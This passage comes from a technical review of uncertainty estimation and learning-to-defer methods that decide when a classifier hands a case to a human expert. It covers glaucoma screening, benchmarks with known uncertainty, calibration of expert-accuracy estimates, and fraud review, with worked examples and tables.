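The researchers then added blur or random noise to the test photographs at five strengths. SWAG gave the best deferral results overall and dropout the worst. Blur had little effect on most methods. Under noise, only SWAG and the variational network still became more accurate as they deferred more. The ensemble did not, even though it had the highest AUC on clean photographs. The two-stage learned-deferral method lost accuracy at every deferral rate under noise, which means it kept photographs it should have deferred.

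SWAG's success may not carry over to other tasks. In tests on CIFAR-10 by Rudner and colleagues, its calibration error was 0.067, compared with 0.043 for an ordinary network. It was also less accurate on corrupted photographs (76.1% against 78.9%). Rudner and colleagues did not test deferral on those photographs, so their results do not directly contradict SWAG's success.

All seven methods failed on photographs from Chákṣu, a collection taken with a camera not used for the training data. Their AUCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. The ensemble detected 4% of the glaucoma cases, and SWAG classified only 21% of the healthy eyes correctly. Wundram and Baumgartner did not test deferral on these photographs because they considered it meaningless with such poor classifiers. The test would still have been useful in practice, because a system that assigned high uncertainty to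 its predictions and sent nearly all these patients to a doctor would have been safe.

### Why dropout did well in one study and badly in the other

The two studies differ in several ways, and neither varied them one at a time. Other experiments or arithmetic support some of the possible causes, but how much each contributed to dropout's failure is conjecture.

One difference is the score. The retinopathy benchmark used the entropy of the average, and the glaucoma study used the variance of the samples. If the logit has mean μ and a small variance v, the variance of the probability is roughly

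(q(1 − q))² · v, where q = σ(μ).

Suppose one photograph has a mean logit of 0 and v = 0.02, and another has a mean logit of 2 and v = 0.2. The predicted probabilities are 50% and 88%, so ranking by entropy defers the first photograph before the second. Ranking by variance reverses the order, because the variances of the probabilities are 0.00125 and 0.0022. A variance estimated from ten samples is also imprecise. For a normal distribution, its standard error is about 47% of the true variance, which is enough to change the order of many cases.

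Mardhani's comparison supports this explanation, since entropy did better than variance with the model and data held fixed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a benchmark of over 242,000 retinal photographs, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for ensembles. In the benchmark's glaucoma part, ranking cases by the ensemble's standard deviation gave an average error rate over all coverages of 0.106, compared with 0.078 for ranking by a single network's top probability. But neither result concerns dropout, and SWAG and the variational network improved with deferral in the glaucoma study using the same variance score, so the score cannot be the whole explanation.

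The position of the dropout may explain the difference. Wundram and Baumgartner applied dropout only after the last pooling layer, at a fixed rate of 0.2. All ten samples therefore share the same final features, and the variance depends only on how much each feature contributes to the logit. If blur or noise distorts the features themselves, every sample contains the same distortion, so the variance cannot reflect uncertainty about it. Band and colleagues tuned the dropout rate and describe dropout as acting on the network's weights in general. Jebeli and colleagues also used dropout only in a small final layer, and averaging 50 passes changed the AUC by at most 0.002 in nine combinations of disease and model, which shows that last-layer dropout can have almost no effect on predictions. No experiment in these studies moved the dropout deeper into the same network to see whether deferral improved.

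The rarity of glaucoma and the choice of metric matter together. Take an invented test set of 10,000 eyes, 300 of them with glaucoma, and a model about as accurate as the dropout network. Suppose it defers 2,000 eyes:

| | Before deferral | Among the 8,000 eyes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma detected | 195 | 65 |
| Glaucoma missed | 105 | 85 |
| Healthy eyes classified correctly | 8,585 | 7,535 |
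| False alarms | 1,115 | 315 |
| Accuracy | 87.8% | 95.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 76.8% | 69.7% |

The system has deferred a fifth of the eyes and two-thirds of the mistakes, and it now misses fewer cases of glaucoma. Balanced accuracy still falls, because many of the diseased eyes it would have detected have gone to the doctor. A falling curve like the one for dropout can therefore occur even when deferral is useful. Whether deferral was useful in the glaucoma study depends on which eyes the dropout network deferred. The choice of metric cannot be the whole explanation for the fall, because balanced accuracy rose for three other methods on the same photographs.

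The rarity of disease also affects training. Wundram and Baumgartner showed the network glaucoma and healthy eyes equally often, which multiplies the odds of glaucoma in the training data by about 32. If the network fits these altered data exactly, a stated probability of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of about 3%. The variance and the entropy are both largest near 0.5, even when disagreement there is no greater than elsewhere, so the system tends to defer eyes that are 97% likely to be healthy. Deferring these eyes is sensible if missing a case is about 32 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if all mistakes are equally bad. In the retinopathy benchmark, balancing the classes in the same way would multiply the odds of disease by only about four.

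Another problem with variance is that it cannot exceed μ(1 − μ), where μ is now the average probability of the disease. Toure and Stephens (2026) point out in *Not Just How Much, But Where* that for a class with an average probability of 0.01, the variance is at most about 0.01, however much the samples disagree. A missed case with a very low probability therefore rarely reaches the top of the list for deferral, and its entropy is low too. To correct this, they divide the variance by 2μ, which raises the score of cases where a few samples point to a rare disease.

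Toure and Stephens tested the new score with a variational network on 39,970 photographs pooled from EyePACS, APTOS and a third collection. They measured how often the model called serious disease safe among the cases it kept, summarised over all coverages. The new score reduced this rate by 34.7% compared with mutual information and by 56.2% compared with variance. Pooling the collections removed the shift between countries, so the gain applies to photographs similar to the training data. They also found that the quality of the posterior approximation affected the uncertainty estimates at least as much as the choice of score.

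Chance may also have affected the results. The glaucoma study reports one figure per method without error bars, and with about 300 diseased eyes, the detection rate has a standard error of nearly three percentage points before any deferral. That standard error grows as the system passes more of those eyes to the doctor. A direct test would take little work. Researchers could use one trained dropout network to rank the same photographs by entropy and by variance, then plot both accuracy and balanced accuracy for each ranking.

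## Benchmarks in which the true uncertainty is known

The eye-screening studies counted mistakes against a single label for each photograph. This can show that a method kept the wrong cases, but not whether it did so because its uncertainty estimates were wrong or because nobody could grade those photographs reliably. Two benchmarks from July and August 2026 separate these causes by obtaining the true uncertainty of each case. One uses images that many people have labelled, and the other generates outcomes from known functions.

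### The best rule when data are insufficient

Both benchmarks use regret, the model's loss minus the loss of a predictor that knows the true parameters. The epistemic rule of Franc and Paplham, described earlier for right-or-wrong answers, works for any loss. It replaces the loss in Chow's rule with regret, so the model defers on case x when E(x), the expected regret averaged over the posterior, is above δ, the fixed penalty for deferring.

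For two common losses, E(x) is a score that practitioners already use:

- Under squared loss, the regret is (μ_θ − μ)², where μ_θ is the mean outcome under parameters θ and μ is the model's prediction, the average of μ_θ over the posterior. The expected regret is therefore the posterior variance of the mean.
- Under log loss, the regret is the KL divergence from the probabilities under θ to the averaged probabilities. Its posterior average is the mutual information between the label and the weights.

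This result justifies the two scores only when they are computed from the exact posterior. With a dropout or mean-field network, they are computed from an approximate posterior, and the proof no longer connects them to the regret.

Franc and Paplham's linear regression example shows what can go wrong. The model is a line with an unknown slope and intercept and a known noise variance. If Σ is the posterior covariance of the slope and intercept, then E(x) = **x**ᵀΣ**x**, where **x** = (x, 1). Suppose the slope and intercept are uncorrelated, each with posterior variance 0.25, so E(x) = 0.25(x² + 1). The table shows the effect of multiplying Σ by a constant, using their penalty of δ = 1 and their standard normal inputs.

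| Σ multiplied by | System defers when \|x\| is above | Deferral rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3.87 | 0.01% |
| 1/2 | 2.65 | 0.8% |
| 1 (correct) | 1.73 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 32% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% |

Multiplying Σ by a constant has the same effect as dividing δ by it, so a new threshold fully corrects the error. The error would barely affect a rule based on total uncertainty. In the example, the noise variance is 2.66 at x = 0, so quartering Σ lowers the total there only from 2.91 to 2.72.

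A covariance with the wrong shape causes errors that are harder to correct. Suppose the training inputs are centred on 2 instead of 0, so that E(x) = 0.25((x − 2)² + 1) and the system should keep cases between 0.27 and 3.73. The slope and intercept are now negatively correlated. Mean-field inference omits this correlation and gives 0.05x² + 0.25, so the system keeps everything between −3.87 and 3.87. The correct uncertainties at x = 3 and x = −3 are 0.5 and 6.5, but mean-field inference gives 0.7 for both, so no threshold can keep the first case and defer the second.

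### Regret measured against many human labels

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured regret on real images. They treated the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. If 90% of people call a picture a cat and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, the regret is 0.29 under log loss. The regret is zero if only the final answer counts, because the model still chooses the most likely label. With this method, mistakes that labellers share count as truth, and the shares are imprecise when an image has few labels.

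They compared fourteen methods on three sources of data:

- CIFAR-10H has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs.
- DCIC is a group of eight image datasets, with subjects such as plankton and tree species.
- APPA-REAL has several guesses of each pictured person's age.

For each method, they ranked the test images by its epistemic score and averaged the loss and the regret on the kept images over all coverages. They then rescaled both averages so that the best possible order scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The table gives the results under log loss for the approximations covered in this report. The DCIC columns are averages over the eight datasets, with networks trained either on one label per image or on the full distribution of labels.

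| Method | CIFAR-10H: loss | CIFAR-10H: regret | DCIC, one label: regret | DCIC, label distributions: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 0.288 | 0.246 | 1.017 | 0.585 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.380 | 0.375 | 0.811 | 0.511 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.506 | 0.476 | 0.930 | 0.523 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.495 | 0.478 | 0.820 | 0.513 |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.573 | 0.540 | 0.918 | 0.552 |
| Dropout, rate 0.5 | 0.591 | 0.557 | 0.872 | 0.552 |

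On CIFAR-10H, SWAG came second of the fourteen methods on both measures, but on DCIC with one label per image, it ordered the images slightly worse than chance. The ranking of methods changed again on APPA-REAL, where dropout at a rate of 0.5 came second for regret, the deep ensemble eleventh and last-layer Laplace twelfth. A team therefore cannot expect the best method on one of these datasets to be best on another.

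The rescaling also removes the effect of prediction quality, which matters to a deferral system. Evidential networks, which output a distribution over probabilities in a single pass, had the best regret on CIFAR-10H after rescaling but the worst before it. They ordered the images well, but their regret on the kept images was large. Without rescaling, the ensemble rises from eighth to third and mean-field inference falls from fourth to sixth. The ensemble was also right on 95.9% of the images, compared with 89.1% for mean-field inference, so it is probably the better choice for deferral despite its lower rank in the table.

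Paplhám and colleagues also trained networks on between 2,000 and 10,000 CIFAR-10 labels and ranked the test images by dropout's epistemic score. The rescaled regret was 0.75 with 2,000 labels and 0.45 with 10,000. Dropout's ranking was therefore worst with the fewest labels, when the average regret was highest and good deferral could have prevented the most harm.

### Epistemic scores that leave most cases tied

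Deferral systems usually use a loss that counts right and wrong answers. According to the theory, the epistemic score to use for this loss is the one from the earlier lesion example: the average of the sampled networks' top probabilities minus the top probability of their averaged prediction. Paplhám and colleagues compared it with total uncertainty, which is one minus the top probability of the averaged prediction. The table gives the rescaled areas on CIFAR-10H.

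| Method | Mistakes: epistemic score | Mistakes: total uncertainty | Regret: epistemic score | Regret: total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 0.291 | 0.194 | 0.173 | 0.113 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.293 | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.121 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.616 | 0.275 | 0.347 | 0.066 |
| Dropout, rate 0.5 | 0.820 | 0.325 | 0.726 | 0.115 |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.922 | 0.336 | 0.868 | 0.100 |
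| Last-layer Laplace | 0.981 | 0.315 | 0.969 | 0.103 |

Total uncertainty did better than the epistemic score in every row, even at finding regret, for which the epistemic score is optimal in theory. With last-layer Laplace, the epistemic score was hardly better than chance.

The likely reason is that the score is exactly zero whenever all the sampled networks choose the same label. For example, if three networks give the same label probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, the top probability of their average and the average of their top probabilities are both 0.78. If an approximation has little spread, its samples agree on nearly every image, and the system has to choose at random among the ties. Methods whose samples disagree more often about the label would suffer less. A team using one of these approximations to avoid mistakes should therefore start with total uncertainty.

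### Mixing the two kinds of uncertainty

An organisation might want to limit both the loss and the regret on the cases that its model keeps. Paplhám and colleagues proved that the rule with the highest coverage under both limits keeps a case when

(1 − λ)A(x) + λE(x) ≤ τ, with λ between ½ and 1.

A(x) is the true aleatoric uncertainty, E(x) is the true regret, and τ is a threshold. The theorem assumes that ties have probability zero.

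λ lies between ½ and 1. Suppose each unit of loss uses an amount a of the allowance and each unit of regret uses an amount b. The loss is A + E and the regret is E, so a kept case uses a(A + E) + bE, which equals aA + (a + b)E. E never gets less weight than A, because it counts towards both limits. λ is ½ when only the loss matters (b = 0), in which case the rule thresholds total uncertainty, and 1 when only the regret matters (a = 0).

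Paplhám and colleagues give an example with two images. On the first, people split evenly between cat and dog, and so does the model, so A is 0.69 and E is 0. On the second, everyone says cat but the model gives cat a probability of only 0.55, so A is 0 and E is 0.60. With λ = ½, the system defers the first image before the second. When λ is above 0.54, it defers the second image first. This makes sense if deferred cases go to a person like the labellers, who would also be guessing on the first image.

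In practice, mixing gained little. For each method, the researchers chose the weighted sum of its two estimates that came closest to the best possible trade-offs. They chose the weights on the test images, which favours mixing. Even so, on all but one dataset, the sum closed only 3% to 9% more of the distance to those trade-offs than the better single estimate did (median over the methods). The exception was a small set of MRI scans on which repeated training runs gave unrelated rankings.

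Most of these datasets are also a weak test of mixing, because loss and regret rank the images almost identically. On CIFAR-10H, regret makes up 69% of the loss, and the methods' rankings on the two measures have a correlation of 0.96. On one of the tree datasets, regret makes up only 23% of the loss for networks trained on label distributions, and the correlation is 0.25.

How well a method recognised unfamiliar images was a poor guide to its regret. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation with the regret ranking was 0.18 for images similar to the training data and 0.04 for very different ones. The DDU method, which measures how rare an image's features were in training, was the best on DCIC at recognising images from other datasets, but it ranked fourteenth of fifteen methods for regret when the networks were trained on label distributions.

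### Tasks with a known posterior

Human labels show how wrong a model's probabilities are, but not how uncertain the model should have been given its training data. That requires a reference posterior. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built regression tasks that have one:

1. They took the inputs from 13 real tables of data, on subjects such as wine, concrete and diamonds, and discarded the outcomes.
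2. They drew a function from a known prior and added noise of known variance to create new outcomes.
3. They combined the same prior with the training data to get the posterior.

Because the prior in the third step is the one that generated the function, this posterior is correct by construction. The researchers used three priors (a Gaussian process, a sum of 200 regression trees and a small neural network), four patterns of noise and two ways of choosing the training data, one of which left the outermost fifth of the inputs with no training cases. They ran 312 tasks, ten times each. The Gaussian process posteriors are exact, and the others come from long sampling runs. As a check, the 90% intervals of the reference posteriors contained the true function about 90% of the time.

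### A correct spread around the wrong prediction

Wizgall and colleagues judge each method by its posterior risk, which is the expected loss of the model's prediction over all the functions that remain plausible. Under squared loss, this is

noise variance + posterior variance + (prediction − posterior mean)².

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty, and the other two make up epistemic uncertainty. The last term, called the deployment gap, is zero if the model predicts the posterior mean, as an exact Bayesian model would. An approximation may predict something else because its prior is wrong, its network is too small or its training stopped at a poor solution.

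Suppose the reference posterior for a patient's blood pressure reading has a mean of 130 and a variance of 16. A model predicts 138 and also gives a variance of 16. Its variance is correct, but its expected squared error, excluding noise, is 16 + 64 = 80. A clinic that refers patients when this error exceeds 50 should refer this one, but the system keeps the case because it estimates the error as 16. It cannot calculate the extra 64 from its own posterior because it would need the reference mean, which it could then simply predict. The Laplace approximation had a similar fault in Gaussian process classification.

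The researchers evaluated each of 17 methods by the rank correlation between its epistemic score and the true epistemic uncertainty. The averages ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. The two best methods were a variational Gaussian process that models varying noise, and SNGP, a neural network with a Gaussian process as its output layer. The two worst were an evidential network and DEUP, which is designed to predict the model's error directly. The Laplace, dropout, SWAG and ensemble versions fell in between. Every method's score tracked the posterior variance more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty, which suggests that the methods largely miss the deployment gap.

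Suppose a system defers the 20% of cases with the highest scores, and that the scores and the true values are jointly normal after rescaling. With a correlation of 0.69 between them, the system would defer about 57% of the cases whose true values are in the top 20%. With a correlation of 0.16, it would defer about 27% of them, compared with 20% for random choice.

Each method's epistemic estimates were also correlated with its aleatoric estimates, with coefficients of 0.57 for SWAG, 0.50 for dropout, 0.40 for Laplace and 0.36 for the ensemble. Some correlation is correct because noisy regions are harder to learn, and the true posterior variance had a correlation of 0.42 with the noise. By that standard, SWAG mixes the two kinds of uncertainty too much, while Laplace is about right.

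These results favour methods based on Gaussian processes, and one of the three priors is a Gaussian process. Methods did better when the prior resembled their own, but the best and worst methods were the same under all three priors. The tasks are small regressions with at most 4,771 training cases, so the ranking may not carry over to large image classifiers.

### Spectral normalisation

SNGP and deep kernel learning both put a Gaussian process on top of a neural network, but SNGP's correlation was 0.65 and deep kernel learning's was only 0.38. One difference is that SNGP uses spectral normalisation to prevent feature collapse. In feature collapse, the network gives an unfamiliar input almost the same internal features as a training case, so the output layer cannot distinguish the two.

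Spectral normalisation caps the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix, which limits how much the layer can stretch distances. It works best in residual networks, where each block adds a correction g(x) to its input. If g stretches distances by at most a factor L < 1, two inputs at distance d are still at least (1 − L)d apart after the block. With L = 0.5, for example, two inputs at distance 1 remain at least 0.5 apart after one block and 0.06 after four. This minimum distance shrinks with depth but never reaches zero, so different inputs stay distinct.

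SNGP and deep kernel learning also differ in how they build their output layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of spectral normalisation. Wizgall and colleagues therefore added it to eight neural network methods. They also tried strong weight decay as a control, to test whether any extra constraint on the weights would help.

Spectral normalisation raised the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four methods that compute uncertainty from the features of a single network. Weight decay raised it by at most half as much. Spectral normalisation helped Laplace methods more in deeper networks, but it did not help dropout or ensembles, which compute uncertainty from disagreement among predictions. This is fairly strong evidence for using spectral normalisation with a Laplace approximation, although the deepest networks tested had only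 four residual blocks.

### Unfamiliar wine

Wizgall and colleagues also trained the methods on white wines and tested whether their epistemic scores were higher for red wines than for other white wines. The table gives the chance that a red wine gets a higher score than a white one. For the last column, the researchers matched the red and white wines by distance from the training data.

| Score | All wines | Matched wines |
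|---|---|---|
| Variational Gaussian process | 97.9% | 53.4% |
| SNGP | 97.6% | 54.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 96.8% | 66.6% |
| Dropout | 93.7% | 52.8% |
| Laplace | 93.3% | 42.4% |
| SWAG | 91.0% | 48.8% |
| Distance from the training data alone | 98.2% | 53.7% |

On all the wines, the methods ranked much as they did on the 312 tasks. Red wines lie so far from white ones that distance alone identifies them. After matching, the red wines still had unusual combinations of features, but the two rankings no longer agreed. The ensemble was now the best of the 17 methods because its members disagreed more about red wines, while the two leaders on the main benchmark were close to chance. Even the ensemble missed most of the available information, since a classifier trained to separate the matched wines reached 95%.

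A clinic that expects patients far outside its training data could therefore reasonably choose SNGP, while an ensemble may be safer if the new patients have familiar values in unfamiliar combinations. But one pair of wine datasets is weak evidence for this choice, and the test does not measure whether deferring the red wines to humans would have prevented large errors.

### Why these results cannot predict a deferral rate

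Both benchmarks test only how well a method orders the cases. Wizgall and colleagues chose rank correlation because the scale of the risk depends on a loss that the methods are not given, and because many uses need only a reliable order. Likewise, multiplying all of a method's scores by a constant does not change the rescaled areas that Paplhám and colleagues use.

A method could therefore get a perfect result in either benchmark and still defer the wrong number of cases. In the regression example with δ = 1, the posterior with a quarter of the correct covariance has a rank correlation of 1 with the true uncertainty, but a system that uses it defers 0.01% of cases instead of 8.3%. These rankings are enough only for a team that sets its threshold to reach a target deferral rate.

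Researchers could also use the data from Wizgall and colleagues to check whether a method's scores are the right size. The data include 1,000 draws from the reference posterior for every task, so researchers could count the cases whose scores exceed a given threshold under the reference and under each approximation. The difference would show how far each method's deferral rate is from the correct one.

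## Systems that also estimate the human expert

Most of the examples so far assumed the expert's accuracy was known. A real system has to estimate it from the expert's past answers, which may be few. Understating the uncertainty in this estimate can raise the deferral rate, whereas understating the uncertainty about the model usually lowers it.

### An expert with three correct answers

Suppose a doctor has seen three cases of some kind and got all three right. The simplest estimate of the doctor's accuracy on such cases is 3/3, or 1.0. A Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally plausible beforehand, has a posterior mean of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s correct answers in n cases, or 0.8 here. If the model assigns 90% probability to its own answer on the next case of this kind, a system using the first estimate defers to the doctor, while one using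 the second keeps the case. If the uniform prior is right, deferring lowers expected accuracy on that case by 10 percentage points.

The estimate of 1.0 has no spread, which is the extreme case of under-dispersion. Point estimates like this one make experts with good records look too good and experts with poor records look too bad. For example, one correct answer in three gives a point estimate of 0.33 but a posterior mean of 0.40.

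The prior matters a lot when the record is this short. If the clinic's other doctors are right about 90% of the time, a prior worth 20 cases at that rate gives an estimate of 21/23, or 0.91, and the system defers after all.

When a network predicts the expert's accuracy from the features of the case, a larger logit variance also moves the predicted probability towards 0.5. The table shows an approximation that sets the variances of both the model's logit and the expert's logit to zero.

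| | Model: mean logit, variance | Expert: mean logit, variance | Correct probabilities (model, expert) | With zero variances (model, expert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 2, 1 | 2.5, 9 | 0.84, 0.76: keep | 0.88, 0.92: defer |
| Case 2 | 2.5, 9 | 2, 1 | 0.76, 0.84: defer | 0.92, 0.88: keep |

Each wrong decision lowers accuracy by about 8 points. Case 1 is probably more common, because a typical dataset has a true label for every example but the expert's answer for only some of them. A system that ignores both uncertainties could therefore defer too often, even though its model is overconfident.

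### A loss that produces impossible probabilities

Many L2D systems train one network to predict both the label and whether to defer. Mozannar and Sontag's loss does this by adding a "defer" output to the K labels. A softmax turns the K + 1 outputs into shares that sum to one, and the loss on a training case with true label y and expert answer M is

−log s_y − 1(M = y) · log s_defer.

Let e be the expert's chance of being right on case x. Averaged over the possible outcomes, the labels have a total weight of 1 in this loss and deferral has a weight of e. The shares that minimise it are therefore

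s_k = p(k | x)/(1 + e) and s_defer = e/(1 + e).

Dividing every term by 1 + e does not change which share is largest, so deferring when s_defer is the largest gives the optimal deferral rule. The expert's accuracy can be recovered as e = s_defer/(1 − s_defer). This is a valid probability only if s_defer is at most 0.5, but a softmax does not enforce this limit, and a share of 0.6 would give an accuracy of 150%.

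Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, give an example with two labels, a model that can only guess and an expert who is always right. The best shares are 0.25 for each label and 0.5 for deferral. A network with shares of 0.05 for each label and 0.9 for deferral also defers, but its shares imply an expert accuracy of 9, which is impossible because accuracy cannot exceed 1.

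They trained such a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The expert's implied accuracy exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images. Capping it at 1 left a calibration error of 0.076 and made the system treat the expert as infallible on those images, although the expert was at most 75% accurate on any class.

Their alternative, the one-vs-all loss, trains K + 1 separate yes-or-no classifiers. One of them predicts whether the expert will be right, and its output σ(g) is always between 0 and 1. The calibration error fell to 0.030. Verma and Nalisnick also proved that this loss leads to the optimal rule, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. However, the label probabilities no longer have to sum to one, so only the highest is usable as a confidence score.

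Treating s_defer as the expert's accuracy does not work either. With an expert who was always right on seven classes and guessed on three, this gave a calibration error of 0.37, compared with 0.033 for the capped formula and 0.017 for one-vs-all. Most of the 0.37 follows from the algebra, since s_defer should be 0.5 when the expert is perfect, and the expert was perfect on 70% of the images.

None of this comes from approximate inference, because the networks in these experiments had a single setting of the weights and no posterior. Exact Bayesian averaging would not fix the softmax version, because each sampled network could still estimate the expert's accuracy as above 1. The one-vs-all loss also does not widen a posterior that is too narrow. Verma and Nalisnick know of no general way to apply temperature scaling to the softmax version, because its outputs all depend on one another.

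The system's accuracy changed much less than its calibration did. One-vs-all was modestly more accurate on CIFAR-10 and at least competitive on skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech. The softmax network can rank the options correctly even when its estimate of the expert's accuracy is wrong. That error does more harm if the system subtracts a fee, weighs different costs or has to choose between experts.

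When a softmax system has several experts, an error in one expert's share also changes the estimates for the others. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) shows that the estimate for expert j becomes s_j/(1 − the sum of all the experts' shares), where s_j is expert j's share of the softmax output. Suppose two experts are right 80% and 60% of the time, so their best shares are 0.33 and 0.25. If training raises the second share to 0.35, the estimate for the first expert rises from 0.80 to 1.05, although that expert's share has not changed. One-vs-all estimates do not depend on each other in this way, though Verma and colleagues found that each version had advantages in practice.

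### Feeding an ensemble's uncertainty to a second network

Another approach lets a network learn how much to trust the model's uncertainty. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021), in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, train in two stages:

1. They train an ensemble of 50 networks to make the diagnosis.
2. A small second network receives the 50 probabilities and two entropies. One entropy measures the uncertainty in the probabilities, and the other measures how evenly the 50 networks split between "disease" and "no disease". The second network answers "disease", "no disease" or "defer".

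If the ensemble's spread were always half as wide as it should be, the second network could learn to compensate, because it learns from outcomes what a given spread means. But it can compensate only for patients like those in its training data, which may explain why the method did badly on noisy photographs in the glaucoma study.

The table compares it with an L2D network that has no uncertainty inputs. The F1 score combines the share of diseased patients the system finds with the share of its positive diagnoses that are correct. It covers only the patients the system did not defer to the human expert.

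| Diagnosis | F1 score of both | Deferral rate with uncertainty inputs | Deferral rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs (X-rays) | 0.96 | 36% | 69% |
| Heart attack (discharge notes) | 0.88 | 38% | 55% |
| Any chronic illness (hospital records) | 0.82 | 49% | 54% |

The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because it had 50 networks and the other had one, so some of the difference may come from better diagnoses. On heart attacks, deferring the patients on whom the ensemble's votes were most evenly split did nearly as well as using the second network. Reaching an F1 score of 0.90 took a deferral rate of 51% with the vote split and 49% with the second network.

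That simple rule helped little on the hospital records. All 50 networks agreed on 86% of the patients, so the entropy of the votes was zero for those patients. The rule could not distinguish between them, so its deferral rate could not usefully exceed 14%, and the F1 score rose only from 0.70 to 0.73. The second network also received the probabilities as input, which differ even when the votes are identical.

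Liu and colleagues had no doctors' answers to learn from, so they gave deferral a constant weight in the training loss. As a result, their system models the machine's uncertainty in detail but barely models the person. The deferral rate was sensitive to this weight. For heart attacks, lowering it from 1.31 to 1.23 raised the rate from 38% to 56%.

### Fraud review when the data change

Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that a system should change its deferral policy when cases are unlike its training data. The estimates behind L2D are least reliable on such cases. The details below are from Pearson's earlier thesis (2024), which has the same main title.

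The thesis describes two systems for reviewing bank account applications. Both measure epistemic uncertainty by how unusual an application is, and neither uses an approximate posterior.

One system gives each application a density score d, which is near 1 for typical applications and near 0 for unusual ones. It multiplies the model's logits by d, which moves the prediction towards 0.5. For each analyst, it uses the logit

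d · g + (1 − d) · logit(average accuracy),

where g is the learned estimate for this application. Suppose the model is 95% sure (a logit of 3), and the learned estimate for an analyst is 62% (a logit of 0.5), although the analyst averages 85%. An ordinary L2D system keeps the case. If d is 0.2, the model's confidence drops to 65% and the analyst's estimated accuracy rises to 82%, so the system defers. The method assumes that the analyst is about as good on unusual applications as on average.

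The other system switches to a different policy for unusual applications. It estimates how common an application's features are among honest applications and among fraudulent ones, and uses held-out data to set a minimum for each class. If an application falls below both minimums, neither label is plausible, and the system sends it to the analyst with the best average record among those who still have time. All other applications go through one-vs-all L2D.

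Accepting a fraudulent applicant has a cost of 1, about 18 times the 0.056 cost of rejecting an honest one. The system weights each training case by the cost of getting it wrong. If an applicant has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, accepting has an expected cost of 0.10 and rejecting has an expected cost of 0.05, so the model should reject. Weighting raises the model's estimated probability of fraud for this applicant from 0.10 to 0.66.

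Analysts also have limited time. For each batch of applications, the system assigns cases to maximize the total estimated chance of being right, with a fixed number of cases per analyst. This step follows *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves et al.), which cut costs by an average of 8.4% in tests with teams of nine simulated analysts. Suppose an analyst has time for one of two cases. On the first, the model has a 70% chance of being right and the analyst 95%. On the second, the figures are 55% and 75%. The analyst should get the first case, even though the model is less sure about the second, because the gain is 25 points instead of 20.

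The quotas fix the deferral rate exactly, so analysts get their full share of cases even if the model would do better on some of them.

Pearson tested the systems on synthetic data based on real applications. An alert model had already flagged about 29,000 applications, 12% of them fraudulent. Pearson added random noise to a fifth of the test cases to imitate changing conditions. The table gives the cost per 100 applications, counting a missed fraud as 1, when five simulated analysts handle 40% of the cases.

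| Noise | Policy switching | Density-adjusted L2D | Ordinary L2D | Deferring unusual cases only | Random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| Categories only | 4.81 | 4.80 | 5.07 | 5.23 | 5.31 |
| Low | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| Medium | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| High | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

Policy switching had an 18% lower cost than ordinary L2D under high noise, but almost no advantage when only the numbers changed. It did better under high noise than under medium noise because heavily altered applications are easier to recognise as unusual. This kind of system has more trouble with small changes that make the model's predictions worse without making the case look strange. Over a wider set of 500 scenarios, when noise was mild and analysts had plenty of time, ordinary L2D usually beat the rule that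 defers only unusual cases. The rule usually did better when noise was heavier, which supports switching between them.

It is less clear whether the whole system is worth running. If 12% of the test applications were fraudulent, rejecting every flagged application would cost 88 × 0.056, or about 4.9 per 100. Only three of the costs in the table are lower. The analysts were also simulated, so the test does not measure how accurate real analysts would be on unusual applications.

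### When experts have answered only some cases

Standard L2D training needs every expert's answer on every training case. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) allows for missing answers by alternating between two steps. The first infers a distribution over the missing answers and over which decision-maker should handle each case. The second retrains the networks that represent the experts, the model and the choice between them, using those distributions in place of the missing data.

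The inference step is mean-field variational inference, applied to answers instead of weights. It treats an expert's missing answer as independent of whether that expert should handle the case. The two are actually dependent, because an expert is a good choice only if their answer is right. Nguyen and colleagues do not compare their approximate distributions with exact ones, so the effect of this assumption is unknown.

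The metric is the area under the curve of the whole team's accuracy against coverage, with 100 as a perfect score. The baseline is an ordinary L2D method that considers only the experts who answered.

| Dataset | Experts | No answers missing | 70% missing: baseline | 70% missing: probabilistic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2, simulated | 75.4 | 67.7 | 71.2 |
| Chaoyang (medical images) | 2 | 89.5 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
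| MiceBone (microscope images) | 8 | 79.6 | 81.3 | 83.1 |

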